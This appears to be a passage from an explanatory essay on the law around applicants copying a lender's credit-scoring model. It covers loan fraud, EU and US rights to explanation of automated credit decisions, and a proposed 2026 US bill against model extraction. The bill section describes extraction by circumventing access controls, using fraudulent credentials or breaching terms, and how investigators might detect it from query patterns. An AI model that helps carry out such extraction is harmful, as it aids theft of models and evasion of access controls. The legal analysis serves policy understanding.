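In the US, knowingly giving a federally insured bank a false figure to influence its decision on a loan is a crime with a maximum penalty of 30 years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the bank lost money. Wire fraud statutes can cover other lenders. In the EU, national law governs fraud. Germany's general fraud offence covers suppressing true facts as well as asserting false ones, but requires a financial loss.

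The applicant who repaid 2 of her debts with a loan from her sister can truthfully answer 2 if the form asks only for debts on her credit report. If it asks for all debts, that answer is false, because she still owes 4. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the statute on false statements to banks doesn't cover statements that are misleading but true. But a misleading half-truth can still be part of a scheme to defraud under other statutes. A group that shares a copy of a model should therefore tell its members to answer the question on the form, whatever figure the copy recommends. Anyone who helps an applicant invent a figure also risks liability.

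### What European operators must explain

Some applicants may not need a copy of the model, because the law already entitles them to an explanation. The GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, normally free and within a month. When a decision that significantly affects them is made solely by automated means, they also have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. Operators long disputed who owed that information and how much they had to give.

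SCHUFA, the credit bureau that OpenSCHUFA investigated, argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. The Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise the bureau could have denied making a decision, and the bank could have said it didn't know how the score worked. The ruling doesn't cover a score that a loan officer treats as a minor consideration.

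In the second case, C-203/22, a mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Sending her a complex formula would not satisfy this duty. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

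Operators can't refuse all disclosure by claiming trade secrecy. The Court required them to submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which must weigh the person's rights against the operator's. It also rejected national rules that exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The authority may still decide that the exact weights should stay secret. Even then, an exact counterfactual can reveal a rule as simple as the invented lender's.

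Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to postpone the Act's main rules on these systems to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the provisions that classify a system as high-risk but not Article 86, so operators may argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

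Two directives may help sooner. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, entitles borrowers to an explanation and a human review of credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data. The Platform Work Directive, which states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters of their automated decision systems and the relative importance of each. This is closer to disclosing a formula's weights than anything a loan applicant receives, but a driver could not calculate her pay from relative importance alone.

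### What American lenders must explain

The US has no equivalent general right, but lenders must explain refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. "You did not reach our qualifying score" is not specific enough, but the official commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

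If the lender relied on a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to give the applicant further information, including any credit score it used and the main factors that lowered that score. She can also get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. Correcting a debt listed in error may be more useful to her than knowing the formula.

The table applies these rules to the refused applicant with an income of 3 and debts of 4.

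| Law | What the lender could tell her | What it could usually withhold |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after the 2025 ruling | With debts of 2, the result would have been approval | The formula, subject to review by an authority or court |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The score decided the outcome, mainly because of her debts | The weights |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Her debts were too high for her income | The debt limit and the weights |
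| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Her bureau score and the main factors that lowered it | The bureau's formula and the lender's cutoff |

She could use the European answer in the first row to plan a repayment. She can learn from the American reasons which part of her finances to look at, but not how much to repay, so a copy of the model could still be useful to her.

### The 2026 measures against distillation

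The campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 led members of Congress to propose new laws. The main bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), was introduced on 15 April. Bill trackers record that the Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0 (The Lobby) on 22 April (Congress Docket). In June, the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, also offered the proposal as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the Act.

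The bill defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorized extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also meet one of three conditions:

- It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials.
- It breaks terms that specifically prohibit using the model's answers to build or improve another model.

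This definition isn't limited to large language models. A lender's model could qualify if its owner is American, keeps the parameters private, and offers access under its own terms through its own website. The definitions don't settle whether a formula with three weights counts as an AI model.

The penalties would apply to fewer people than the definition covers. The government would publish a list of attackers and consider adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. It could also block their property in the United States. These measures target foreign "entities of concern", so they would not apply to an American applicant who copied her bank's model. But that term includes any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack, even without a link to China or Russia. A German researcher who copied an American company's hiring model in breach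 of its terms could therefore face these penalties, even if she did it to look for discrimination.

Investigators could infer a person's purpose from the volume and timing of queries, their concentration on particular capabilities, or the coordinated use of several accounts. An honest audit team might query a service in the same ways. The bill exempts model training that the owner allows, in its terms or by express authorization, and training that falls within a "permitted exception", but it has no separate exemption for research. A researcher who only compared the answers to paired applications would have a better argument, because she would not be building another model. Applicants who pool letters from genuine applications would also have a better argument, unless the lender's terms specifically ban using its decisions to build a model.

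Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but objects that private terms of service, which operators write and can change at any time, would help determine who faces federal sanctions. Maldonado would instead require intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and would explicitly protect academic research and legitimate security testing. Under that definition, a foreign auditor who used her real name would not risk sanctions just for breaking a website's terms. Maldonado also wants a public summary of the evidence for each listing, since the government would probably rely on disclosures from AI companies.

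*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a second House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST could also designate other people or organisations as entities of concern. It would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models. The bill would create no penalties for copying, but operators might apply the standards to all their users, so a definition that ignored auditing could make it harder for researchers to get access.
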